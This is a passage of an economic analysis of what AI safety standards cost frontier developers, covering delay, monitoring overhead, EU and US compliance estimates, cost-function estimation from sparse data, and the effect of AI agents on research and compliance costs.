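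Short product lives make delays more expensive. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 probably did not recoup its development costs during its four months as OpenAI's main model. A six-week delay to GPT-5 would have cut that time by more than a third if its successor had still launched on schedule.

The cost also depends on whether the standard delays rivals too. Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI quoted by Xataka, worries that a company that skips safeguards could gain weeks or months on one that adopts them, and he argues for common standards. Suppose $30m of the example developer's $50m a week would come from customers it wins from rivals. If a standard delayed every developer equally, the example developer would keep its existing customers and lose only the other $20m a week, or $120m in all.

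When a delay moves a sale from one developer to another, most of the first developer's loss is not a cost to society. Society loses because people get a better model six weeks later, and part of that loss doesn't appear in any developer's profit. A regulator therefore needs to estimate the delay's cost to the developer, to predict how the developer will behave, and its cost to society, to decide whether the standard is worthwhile.

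Finally, six weeks of testing may delay a release by less than six weeks. If the developer can do four weeks of the tests while it finishes the product, the delay is two weeks and costs $100m. The regulator should ask for the release schedule with and without the tests, because it can't tell from the number of weeks spent testing which tests hold up the release.

### What the developer would do anyway

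The $650m is the total cost of meeting the standard. If the developer would have done half the monitoring anyway, the regulator subtracts $150m, which leaves an incremental cost of $500m, or 6.25% of the $8bn the developer spends on research compute and staff.

The answer changes a great deal with the share of monitoring in the baseline and with the treatment of delay.

| Monitoring that would happen anyway | Delay ignored | Profit postponed | Profit lost |
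|---|---|---|---|
| None | $350m | $380m | $650m |
| Half | $200m | $230m | $500m |
| All | $50m | $80m | $350m |

Every cell uses the same prices and the same 20% overhead, but the highest figure is thirteen times the lowest. Two analysts who agree on the prices could therefore estimate the standard's cost at 0.6% or 8% of the research budget.

The right baseline for costing a standard is what the developer would do in future without it, which can differ from what the developer does today. OpenAI introduced its monitoring voluntarily, so a monitoring standard might add almost nothing to its costs in the first year. But companies can withdraw voluntary measures, as Anthropic did with its pledge to stop training dangerous models. The standard would cost OpenAI money in any year when the company would otherwise have cut back its monitoring.

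A developer may also start monitoring early because it expects the standard. If the regulator then treats that monitoring as voluntary, the standard appears to cost nothing. The regulator can best avoid this error by recording each developer's plans before announcing a proposal.

Existing laws belong in the baseline too. If California already requires $6m of the example developer's reporting, a federal standard that accepts the same reports adds only $4m. From 2028, the federal standard would also add nothing for the $10m audit if the auditor's work for Illinois satisfied it.

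The regulator can test its baseline after the standard takes effect. In the central case, the developer's purchases should rise by $200m, because the other $300m of the cost is lost profit. If purchases rise by only $50m, the developer probably either would have done all the monitoring without the standard or isn't doing it now.

### From a single figure to a range

To see which inputs matter, the regulator can change them one at a time.

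| Change from the central case | Incremental cost |
|---|---|
| No change | $500m |
| Monitoring overhead of 10% | $425m |
| Monitoring overhead of 30% | $575m |
| Tests and audits cost twice as much | $540m |
| Reporting costs twice as much | $510m |
| Delay of two weeks | $300m |
| Delay of ten weeks | $700m |

The length of the delay matters far more than the cost of reporting, so the regulator should study release schedules before refining its estimate of paperwork hours.

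The standard would cost $150m if every uncertain input turned out favourably, with a two-week delay and all the monitoring in the baseline. It would cost $1,050m if none of the monitoring were in the baseline, the delay lasted ten weeks, the overhead were 30%, and tests, audits and reporting cost double. The inputs are unlikely to be all favourable or all unfavourable, so these figures are outer limits. The regulator can publish them with the central figure and say which assumptions would raise or lower the cost.

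### Estimates for the EU AI Act

In December 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, costed item by item a draft rule for general-purpose AI models, the European Parliament's Article 28b. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* estimated that compliance would cost 1.34% of the investment needed for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and 0.07% for one trained with 10²⁶.

| Item | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
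|---|---|---|
| Extra internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality system | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €1.4m |
| Investment in the model | €61m | €1,993m |

Internal evaluations of the smaller model take five people three months at San Francisco salaries. An external evaluation takes ten days of expert time a month at $3,000 a day, plus fees and the developer's staff. The largest models need a stricter evaluation and will probably fail the first time, so The Future Society allows for 1.9 evaluations on average. It leaves out safety work that developers already do, such as training models to filter harmful speech.

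The percentages fall steeply because the investment grows 33-fold while the cost of compliance rises by only about 70%. They are also low because the investment includes the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can use for more than one model. For GPT-4, The Future Society estimates compliance at 0.22% of an investment of €457m. If the developer used the chips for four models, the share would still be only about 0.7%.

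More importantly, the estimate omits the compute that evaluations use and the cost of delay, although it assumes that a strict evaluation takes up to three months. With 1.9 evaluations, the largest model could be delayed by almost six months. At the example developer's $50m a week, that would cost about $1.2bn, compared with the €1.4m in the table. The $1.2bn is an upper limit, because developers can do other work during an evaluation. But even one week of delay would cost the example developer many times The Future Society's total.

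Article 28b never became law. The final AI Act of 2024 replaced it with separate duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The Future Society's percentages therefore do not describe the current rules, though its list of items is still useful.

According to The Future Society, the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the EU AI Act estimated that technical documentation for a high-risk AI system (one used in a sensitive area such as hiring) costs about €20,000 to €30,000, and a quality management system about €330,000. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an added cost of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system.

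Critics and defenders of the Act can both quote the Commission, because its cost estimate for each AI system is about a tenth of its estimate for a quality system. A company sets up a quality system once and can use it for many products. A company with ten high-risk systems would pay €330,000 once for the quality system and perhaps €250,000 in total for documentation, or €58,000 per system. An analyst who counted a new quality system for each product would get €355,000 per system, about six times too much. For a company that already has a suitable quality system, the added cost is close to the cost of documentation alone.

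The EU has kept its rules for high-risk systems but postponed those for stand-alone systems to December 2027. Mills notes that this gives companies more time without making compliance cheaper. The Commission's figures are for products built with AI, so a regulator can learn little from them about the cost of developing a frontier model.

### Estimates for California and a US reporting rule

In March 2025, Will Rinehart asked three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that each rule would require (Rinehart 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). He compared their answers with official estimates for two sets of California privacy rules and a proposed federal reporting rule. Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets.

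| Rule | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Privacy risk assessment, later years | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | Grok 380, Claude 1,140 |

Rinehart concludes that governments probably underestimate these costs. His evidence is stronger for later years, for which all three models' estimates were higher than California's. For the first year, ChatGPT's estimates were close to California's or lower.

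Nobody has compared these answers with the hours that companies worked. The models also learned from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Official estimates have a poor record too. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office that found one estimate as much as $270m too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

The estimate also depends on the hourly rate. California multiplied 120 hours by $56.40, a blend of office, compliance and legal wages, to get $6,768 per business. Rinehart points out that small businesses often hire consultants, whose rate of $148 an hour would bring the cost to $17,760.

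Rinehart's ten-year totals are less reliable than his figures for hours. California expected the risk assessments to cost $207m in the first year and $31m to $62m in each later year, which adds up to between $0.5bn and $0.8bn over ten years. Rinehart gets $4.4bn to $7bn from the same inputs, even after discounting, which should make the total smaller. His totals for automated decisions are also about nine times those calculated from the official figures. Either he made an assumption he doesn't explain or he miscalculated, so a regulator should recalculate the totals from his hours.

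The federal rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department, would have required developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report every quarter. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on this. Rinehart divides by 15 to get 333 hours each, but with only five companies the figure would be 1,000, close to Claude's estimate. Industry groups called the 5,000 hours far too low, and one chief executive suggested that a company might pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Over 333 hours, that is at least $1,700 an hour, so she must have expected much more work or included other costs.

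Neither rule exists in the form Rinehart costed. California adopted a narrower version of its privacy rules in September 2025. The federal proposal relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and federal safeguards for frontier AI are now largely voluntary. Tam writes in *United States* that binding duties come from the states instead, and that New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

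The dispute over reporting hours hardly matters for a frontier developer. Even 1,140 hours at $148 would cost about $169,000, or less than 2% of the example developer's $10m reporting budget. The dispute matters more for California's privacy rules, which could apply to as many as 52,000 businesses.

### Is compliance cheap?

The argument that compliance is cheap is strongest for tests, audits and reports. These cost the example developer $50m, or 0.6% of its research budget, similar to The Future Society's percentages. That share tends to shrink as developers grow.

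The argument that compliance is expensive depends mostly on the costs of monitoring and delay, which make up $450m of the $500m incremental cost in the example. The Future Society did not estimate either cost, so its result can be right for the duties it covered but far too low for a standard that also requires monitoring or delays a release.

Safeguards can also reduce the capability a developer gets from its research budget. OpenAI says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many workloads were still on hold when it published its post. If a security rule made the example developer's research 2% less productive, the loss would be about $160m a year, more than three times the cost of tests, audits and reporting.

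False alarms add to this loss. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is mistaken. A training run that uses $10m of compute a week wastes about $60,000 for each idle hour. A regulator can estimate the yearly cost from the number of pauses and their average length.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised a separate objection in November 2026, arguing that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would raise smaller developers' costs and help better-funded rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his claim that leading models use about 100 times that much compute.

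Whether he is right depends on how much the fixed duties cost. A training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $22m at the prices used earlier. The Future Society's duties would add about €1m for a model of that size, or around 5%. The example developer's tests, audits and reports would cost $50m, more than twice as much as the run. A revenue threshold like California's $500m would exempt the smallest firms, but a company just above it would still spend 10% of its revenue on them.

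The cost of monitoring grows with the compute it covers, so monitoring doesn't create the same disadvantage. A developer with a tenth as much inference to monitor would pay about $30m instead of $300m, if it could buy or build an equally efficient system.

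## Estimating a cost function from data

The item-by-item method gives the cost of one standard at a time. A regulator could use an estimated cost function to price many standards and to predict how far developers would replace chips with staff when prices change. To estimate the function, the regulator collects the total cost, outputs and input prices of several developers over several years. It then chooses a formula with unknown coefficients and finds the values that best fit the data. The slope of the fitted formula with respect to safety is the marginal cost of safety.

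Economists have estimated cost functions for power companies and factories for decades. But frontier AI has so few developers that the regulator's choice of formula can largely determine the estimate.

### Three formulas

The simplest choice is the Cobb–Douglas form:

ln C = a + b₁ ln q + b₂ ln s + b₃ ln r + b₄ ln w + b₅ ln m + b₆ t

As before, C is total cost, q is capability, s is safety, r is the price of compute and w is the wage. The price of outside services is m, and t is now the year. Because the equation uses logarithms, each coefficient from b₁ to b₅ is an elasticity, the percentage change in cost when its variable rises by 1%. If b₂ is 0.07, the example developer's $8bn bill for research compute and staff rises by about $5.6m when safety rises by 1%.

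This formula makes two strong assumptions. Each input's share of total cost stays fixed when prices change, and the marginal cost of safety falls as safety rises whenever b₂ is below 1. With b₂ at 0.07, doubling safety would add about $400m to the example developer's costs, less than the $560m it already spends on safety. Since the marginal cost of safety usually rises, a regulator who relied on this formula would probably underestimate the cost of a strict standard.

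The constant-elasticity form, or CES, lets the data decide how easily one input replaces another. For compute and staff it reads:

C = Q × [γ^σ × r^(1−σ) + (1−γ)^σ × w^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

Q is the amount of research, γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0, the developer needs compute and staff in fixed proportions. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When σ is above 1, compute takes a larger share of the budget as compute gets cheaper. The CES form assumes σ is the same at all prices and scales of research.

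The translog form adds squares and products of the variables:

ln C = a + Σ bᵢxᵢ + ½ Σ Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here x₁ to x₆ are the six variables of the Cobb–Douglas, in the same order and with the same logarithms. The translog can approximate any smooth cost function near the middle of the data, so it assumes much less about substitution than the Cobb–Douglas does and lets marginal cost rise or fall. It can give absurd results, such as a negative share of spending on staff, when applied far from the data. A regulator should check for such results before using it to estimate the cost of a standard much stricter than current practice.

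### Too few developers for a translog

A translog in six variables has one constant, six b coefficients and 21 different c coefficients, for a total of 28. Doubling all three input prices must double total cost, which fixes seven of the coefficients and leaves 21 to estimate. Five developers observed over four years provide only 20 observations. Many different sets of coefficients would then fit every observation exactly but imply different marginal costs of safety, so a perfect fit is a reason to distrust the estimates.

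Cost shares provide more information. Multiplying both sides of Shephard's lemma, ∂C/∂r = K, by r/C gives compute's share of total cost, which in the translog is

b₃ + c₃₁ ln q + c₃₂ ln s + c₃₃ ln r + c₃₄ ln w + c₃₅ ln m + c₃₆ t

All these coefficients are already in the cost formula, so the regulator gets more data without having to estimate more coefficients. The three shares add up to one, so each observation adds two extra numbers. This gives the regulator 60 numbers from which to estimate 21 coefficients.

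That is less adequate than it sounds, because the share equations contain only 11 of the 21 coefficients. The regulator has to estimate the other ten, including b₂ and three of the c coefficients that determine the marginal cost of safety, from the 20 figures for total cost. If it also gives each developer its own constant, to allow for lasting differences in efficiency, it has to estimate 14 coefficients from those figures.

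A Cobb–Douglas cost function has only six coefficients after the price rule, so 20 observations are enough to fit one. But it sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, so the regulator learns nothing about substitution from fitting it. The estimate for safety would also be imprecise, because safety is a small part of total cost. If the regulator estimated b₂ at 0.07 with a standard error of 0.05, the cost of 10% more safety could plausibly be anywhere from about −$20m to $130m.

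The regulator could instead fit a formula to the safety budget alone, so that random variation in capability spending would no longer make the cost of safety harder to estimate. But the regulator would first have to decide how much of each shared cost to count as safety spending, and any mistake in doing so would affect the estimate.

### What the elasticity of substitution changes

When staff become more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising developer uses more compute per member of staff. If the relative price of staff is multiplied by k, the ratio of compute to staff is multiplied by k^σ. A 30% fall in the price of compute multiplies the relative price of staff by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

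The table shows how this affects the example developer's research and how much it would cost the developer to do 50% more safety work in a year when it cannot get more chips for that work.

| Elasticity | Rise in compute per member of staff if compute is 30% cheaper | Cost of the current $8bn of research at the lower price | Extra cost of 50% more safety work without more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
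| 0.5 | 20% | $6.16bn | $2,800m |
| 1 | 43% | $6.12bn | $422m |
| 1.5 | 71% | $6.09bn | $355m |

The elasticity greatly affects the mix of inputs but hardly affects the total cost of the research. A regulator who only wants to know how a moderate change in chip prices affects the total can use any of the three values.

The elasticity matters far more when chips are short. If the developer could buy chips and hire staff freely at current prices, a 50% increase in safety work would cost $280m. If it can't get more chips, it has to rely on extra staff alone. At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of staff could not raise safety work by more than 56%, so a 50% increase is close to impossible. The regulator should therefore check whether a standard will take effect during a chip shortage before deciding how much effort to put into estimating the elasticity.

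Estimates of the elasticity of substitution for the wider economy are a weak guide to AI research. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 between capital and labour in the United States, but notes that it concerns traditional capital. Researchers may find it easier or harder to replace some experiments with careful thought than a factory does to replace machines with workers.

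### Two estimates for frontier developers

Whitfill and Wu (2025) make the closest attempt to measure this elasticity for frontier developers in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They wanted to know whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves without more chips. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25.

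They did not fit a whole cost function. For a developer that minimises its costs under the CES form,

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where K is research compute and L is staff. They therefore compared compute per employee with wages relative to chip prices, allowing each company its own constant. The slope was 2.58, which means that compute and staff replace each other very easily.

Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models, so each experiment needs more compute as models grow. When they added training compute to the equation, the slope fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra staff are useless without extra experiments. If compute became 30% cheaper, the first result implies that a developer would use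 2.5 times as much of it per member of staff, while with an elasticity of zero that ratio would not change.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both versions with different data and methods.

| Data or method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
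| Local wage levels as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 falls below 1, in the range where the two inputs are complements. With a standard error of about 0.1, the true value could still be slightly above 1. Even so, calculating chip prices differently removed the evidence for easy substitution. Poor wage data are probably not the main problem, because the two versions disagree just as much for DeepMind, which has the best wage data.

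The second version has a more basic flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no time series for research compute, so they relied on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Once training compute is in the equation, the estimated elasticity depends only on how the number of employees changed, so it is very weak evidence about whether staff can replace experiments.

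The first version is less sensitive to this assumption, because each company's constant absorbs the error if the true ratio was different but steady. The bigger problem is that compute per employee and the relative price of staff both rose over a decade in which many other things changed too.

Suppose wages rose fourfold relative to chip prices. At an elasticity of 2.58, compute per employee would rise about 36-fold. But if developers would have raised it ninefold anyway, because they had learned that larger models work better, prices would explain only the remaining fourfold rise and the true elasticity would be 1. A regulator can check for this by adding a time trend. If the estimate changes sharply, the regulator cannot use the data to separate the effect of prices from that of other changes.

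### Shares, surveys and experiments

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They describe several other ways to learn how research depends on its inputs, some of which need very little data.

One way to estimate the elasticities of output is to read them directly from a budget. A cost-minimising firm buys each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same amount of output. If doubling all inputs also doubles output, an input's share of spending equals the percentage rise in output from using 1% more of that input. Compute is 64% of the example developer's safety budget, so 1% more compute would produce 0.64% more safety work.

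The regulator can use these shares as the exponents of a Cobb–Douglas function without running a regression, but they depend heavily on what it counts as safety. On the narrow total from the baseline, $240m of compute and $200m of staff give exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. On the broad total, $660m of compute and the same staff spending give 0.77 and 0.23. The regulator also cannot estimate σ from a single budget, because CES functions with any elasticity can match the same shares at one set of prices.

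Comparing staff's share of costs over time could help. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues, from Epoch AI's work on training costs, that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training. More recently, Epoch AI found in stock-market documents that MiniMax spent $48m on staff over nine months and Z.ai spent $72m over six. Those amounts were 25% and 28%, respectively, of each company's combined spending on staff and research compute.

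A real rise in compute's share from two thirds to about three quarters would suggest an elasticity above 1 if compute had become cheaper relative to staff, and below 1 if it had become more expensive. But the two Chinese companies are much smaller than the developers of the largest models, and their staff costs include people who do no research. The difference may therefore come from which companies and staff Epoch counted, rather than from a change in how developers work.

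Managers may know more than the accounts show. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. But doubling is too small a change to be useful. Under the CES formula, doubling the example developer's safety staff with the same compute would raise output by 22% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 31% at 1.5, and few managers could tell these apart. With ten times the staff, the increases would be 47% and 182%, which are much easier to distinguish, although managers have less experience to base an answer on.

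The same survey can test whether developers minimise costs. Suppose managers say that doubling research staff would raise output by 40% and doubling compute would raise it by 20%. If elasticities are roughly constant, a cost-minimising developer would spend nearly twice as much on staff as on compute, but the example developer spends only a third as much on staff as on compute. Perhaps it can't hire enough good researchers at current wages, or perhaps the managers are wrong. The regulator should not treat the developer's cost shares as elasticities until it knows the reason.

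The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which a developer gave research teams random amounts of staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues think this would be expensive, and suggest replacing some of the staff with AI agents to reduce the cost. But agents complicate the estimate because they do the work of staff while their cost is counted as compute. Whitfill and Wu could assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025, but a regulator using data from 2026 needs to count the compute that runs research agents separately. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this compute.

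### Results from other industries

The method can work well when there are enough firms and a clear unit of output. In *Economies of Scale in U.S. Electric Power Generation* (1976), Christensen and Greene fitted a translog cost function and its cost-share equations to data on more than a hundred US power companies for both 1955 and 1970. In 1955, nearly all of the companies could have lowered their average cost by growing. By 1970, most electricity came from companies so large that further growth would have lowered their average cost only a little.

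That result mattered for policy because it meant that competition between several producers need not raise the cost of electricity. A cost function is harder to estimate for AI developers, because their products are not uniform like kilowatt-hours and their input prices do not vary from place to place as fuel prices do.

In *The Cost of Environmental Protection* (2001), Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih studied a question closer to safety: whether the environmental spending that factories report matches the true cost. Reported spending can overstate that cost if new equipment also makes production more efficient, or understate it if the rules disrupt other work. They fitted cost functions to data from a large set of US manufacturing plants and found that, after controlling for lasting differences between plants, an extra dollar of reported spending raised total costs by 82 cents.

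The standard error was 42 cents, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to $1.64. On these figures, if the example developer reported $240m of extra safety spending under a standard, the central estimate of its true cost would be $197m, with a range from about zero to $394m. If so much uncertainty remained with a large set of plants, data from a few AI developers will not be enough to tell whether reported safety spending overstates or understates the true cost.

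A simpler method may be more useful for estimating staff costs. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic combined data on the occupations in each workplace with descriptions of the tasks in each job to estimate how much pay goes to complying with regulations. From 2002 to 2014, firms spent an average of 1.34% of their wage bill on compliance, and the share was highest in workplaces of about 500 people.

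An AI regulator could do the same with job descriptions and payroll, without choosing a cost function. The estimate would include staff who write reports or prepare for audits, but it would miss automated monitoring, the largest purchase in the item-by-item estimate. It would also measure total compliance work rather than the incremental cost of a new rule.

### Problems that more observations would not solve

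Safety has no agreed unit, so the predicted cost can depend on which one the regulator picks. Suppose better training reduces a model's failure rate on a safety test from 2% to 1% and raises the example developer's costs by 5%, or $400m. One analyst might measure safety by the pass rate, which rises from 98% to 99%, while another might use the number of tests per failure, which doubles from 50 to 100.

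Both can fit a Cobb–Douglas function perfectly to these two points. But the first predicts that cutting failures again, to 0.5%, would cost about $206m, while the second predicts $420m. A regulator should repeat the estimate with every reasonable unit and treat a large difference between the answers as part of the uncertainty.

Developers also choose inputs and outputs together. A developer with excellent engineers may achieve more safety at a lower cost than its rivals, which would make safety seem to save money in a simple comparison. A developer with a more dangerous model may spend more on both safety and capability, which would make safety seem more expensive than it is. The regulator should suspect the first problem if the estimated marginal cost is negative, and either problem if the estimate changes a lot when each developer gets its own constant.

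Economists often deal with this by using an instrument, a variable that changes the price a firm faces without otherwise affecting its choices. Whitfill and Wu used local wage levels for skilled workers, reasoning that these affect what a developer pays its staff but not how AI research works. In their second version, the instrument was slightly weaker than the usual rule of thumb requires. It could also fail in a place like San Francisco, where AI companies are large enough to push up local wages themselves.

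Chip prices create a different difficulty, because developers buy similar chips in the same world market. Five developers over four years might provide 20 observations of cost but only about four different chip prices. If the regulator controls for everything else that changed from year to year, almost no price variation remains, and the estimated coefficient on the price of compute will have a very large standard error. Differences in contracts would add some variation, and so would the shadow price of compute, if developers would disclose which projects they had refused.

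Developers also spend money on a model before they release it. To estimate what share of compute went to final training runs, Denain and Wu matched the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai to models released one quarter later. The choice of delay matters when spending grows quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. At those rates, changing the delay by one quarter would change a model's apparent compute cost by about 40% for Anthropic and 30% for OpenAI.

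### What company filings add

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale is the largest new source of cost data. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the company spent $7.33bn on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65bn in operating expenses. Epoch had earlier estimated from press reports that it spent $6.8bn on compute, out of $9.7bn. Epoch's compute figure was 7% too low, but its figure for all other expenses, including staff, was $2.9bn instead of $5.3bn. A regulator using the press figures would therefore have calculated compute's share of costs as 70% instead of 58%.

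Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports an operating loss of $693m for the first half of 2026, down from $2.1bn a year earlier. Adding each loss to that period's revenue gives total operating costs of about $17.0bn and $3.3bn respectively. Compute's share of these costs therefore fell from 71% to 53% in a year.

That fall is easy to misread because the other costs include much more than people. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, marketing and fees to partners that resell Claude took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $3.1bn, compared with about $0.1bn a year earlier. These costs follow sales and have little to do with research, so the regulator should remove them before estimating substitution. Otherwise, if chip rents had risen 30% relative to wages over the year, a CES formula with only two inputs would give an elasticity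 of about 4, implying that Anthropic replaces chips with people extremely easily.

The prospectus also does not give the price or quantity of compute. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose the proportions. The same total spending could therefore cover a smaller number of expensive chip-hours or a larger number of cheap ones. The filing puts headcount at about 5,300, according to thezvi, but that figure does not show average pay or how many people work on safety.

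The prices in these contracts may not be market prices either. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models, so a discount on chips could be part of a wider deal. Similarly, capefearadvisors reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34bn of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, a major shareholder. The regulator should compare these prices with what the same supplier charges customers in which it owns no shares.

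Public documents give usable cost totals for only four developers, each covering one to three periods of six months to a year. Even if all the figures were comparable, there would barely be enough to fit a Cobb–Douglas function with six coefficients, and almost none would be left to test it. None of the documents reports safety spending separately, so the regulator would have to get the figures for s and its cost from the developers.

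## Testing whether the cost function is stable

A cost function is stable if the coefficients estimated from past data still predict costs after prices, technology or rules have changed. A function that fits the last four years well may still be wrong about next year's costs. Costs can change a lot without making the function unstable. If chip prices double, for example, the function passes a test of stability when the example developer's bill rises by as much as the formula predicts, and fails when the regulator needs new coefficients to explain the new bill.

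The formulas in the last section include the year, so they can account for steady technical progress. If progress speeds up, an old cost estimate will be too high. More capable models may also need more safety work to stay equally safe, which would make an old estimate too low. Developers may also change how they work because of the standard, which could make an old estimate too high or too low.

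### A falling overhead and a rising bill

In the item-by-item estimate, monitoring added 20%, or $300m, to $1.5bn of internal inference. Suppose the overhead halves each year while the compute covered by the standard triples.

| | Covered compute | Overhead | Monitoring bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | $1.5bn | 20% | $300m |
| Next year | $4.5bn | 10% | $450m |
| Year after | $13.5bn | 5% | $675m |

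The bill grows by half each year because compute triples while the overhead halves (3 × ½ = 1.5). A regulator who accounted only for the falling overhead would predict a bill of $75m after two years, and one who accounted only for the growing compute would predict $2.7bn. The developer could accurately report both rising costs and a large efficiency gain in the same year.

Small errors in estimating either trend compound. If the overhead fell by 40% a year instead of by half, the bill after two years would be $972m. It would stay at $300m only if the overhead fell by two thirds every year. That is possible, since the overhead of misuse classifiers fell even faster between 2025 and 2026, but a fall in one safeguard's overhead is only weak evidence that another's will fall as fast.

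The regulator can separate technical progress from a rising safety requirement by estimating what an older model's safety work would cost today. Suppose the example developer's safety spending rises from $560m one year to $700m the next. If its engineers could now make the old model equally safe for $280m, progress has halved the cost of the same safety work, and the new model needs two and a half times as much of it. A formula fitted only to total spending would show a 25% increase, and would mislead the regulator as soon as the rate of progress or the growth in required work changed.

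### The cost of a fixed capability

Training costs show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that the cost of training a model of any given capability was falling about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. The report attributed this to cheaper hardware and to better algorithms, which were halving the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every eight to nine months.

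Meanwhile, the cost of training the largest models was doubling about every ten months. CNAS put the full cost of a frontier model at around $100m in early 2024. If both trends lasted five years, training a model with the same capability would cost $100,000, and training a new frontier model would cost $6.4bn.

A regulator therefore needs to know whether its standard applies to a fixed level of capability or to whichever models are at the frontier. If it applies to any model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, for example, the cost of compliance may fall for each developer while the standard covers many more developers. Suppose five developers each spend $50m on tests, audits and reports. If the cost per developer halves but the standard grows to cover 20 developers, the industry's total cost doubles from $250m to $500m.

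A regulator can check the CNAS trend by asking several developers what they would now pay to match a 2024 model on the same tests. If the trend holds, a capability that cost $100m in March 2024 should cost about $3m by September 2026, halfway through the five years. The actual figure may be higher, because chip rents had risen by about 30% by May 2026, and CNAS warned that progress could spread more slowly if developers kept their methods secret, as some had begun to do.

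The trend describes the cost of capability. Even if it held, safety work that needs human judgement, or that has to keep up with cleverer attackers, could get cheaper much more slowly.

### AI as a research input

AI agents do a growing share of the research work that staff used to do. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Ghaffary reported that the company said in September that Claude drove over a quarter of its research and development.

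It is harder to tell how much this reduces the cost of research. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

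The change affects the coefficients as well as the total. Suppose agents take over half the work of the example developer's safety staff at a tenth of the cost. Staff spending falls from $200m to $100m, safety compute rises from $360m to $370m, and compute's share of the safety budget rises from 64% to 79%. In a Cobb–Douglas function that share is a coefficient, so the old estimate is wrong. If chip prices then rose by 30% and the developer used the same number of chip-hours, the extra cost calculated from the old share would be $91m, while the true figure would be $111m.

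A regulator should not extrapolate early savings very far. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. If safety researchers spend a quarter of their time on review and agents take over everything else, each researcher can handle at most four times as much work, however fast the agents become. If review takes half of their time, each can handle at most twice as much.

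The agents' results also may not hold up. In the nine-agent demonstration described earlier, the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The cost of the research should include the cost of making the method work at that scale.

### Automated compliance

If agents can do research, they can probably do much of the work a standard requires. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that forecasts of compliance costs will be too high if they don't account for this. It predicts that AI will take over much of the testing of models for dangerous abilities, searching for security flaws, writing reports and answering regulators' questions.

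The paper acknowledges limits to this argument. AI agents can't guard a data centre, and some tests need people by design. If a rule requires a six-month wait before release, automation can't shorten it.

These limits matter a lot for the example developer, because most of its $500m incremental cost comes from delay and from monitoring, which is already automated. If AI did all the reporting, the audit and the staff work on tests for free, the developer would save about $30m, or 6%.

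Automation would save far more if it made the tests faster. Cutting the delay from six weeks to two would save $200m, as long as the tests are holding up the release and the rule doesn't set a minimum waiting period. The regulator should therefore ask how automation will change the release schedule before asking how many compliance staff the developer will need.

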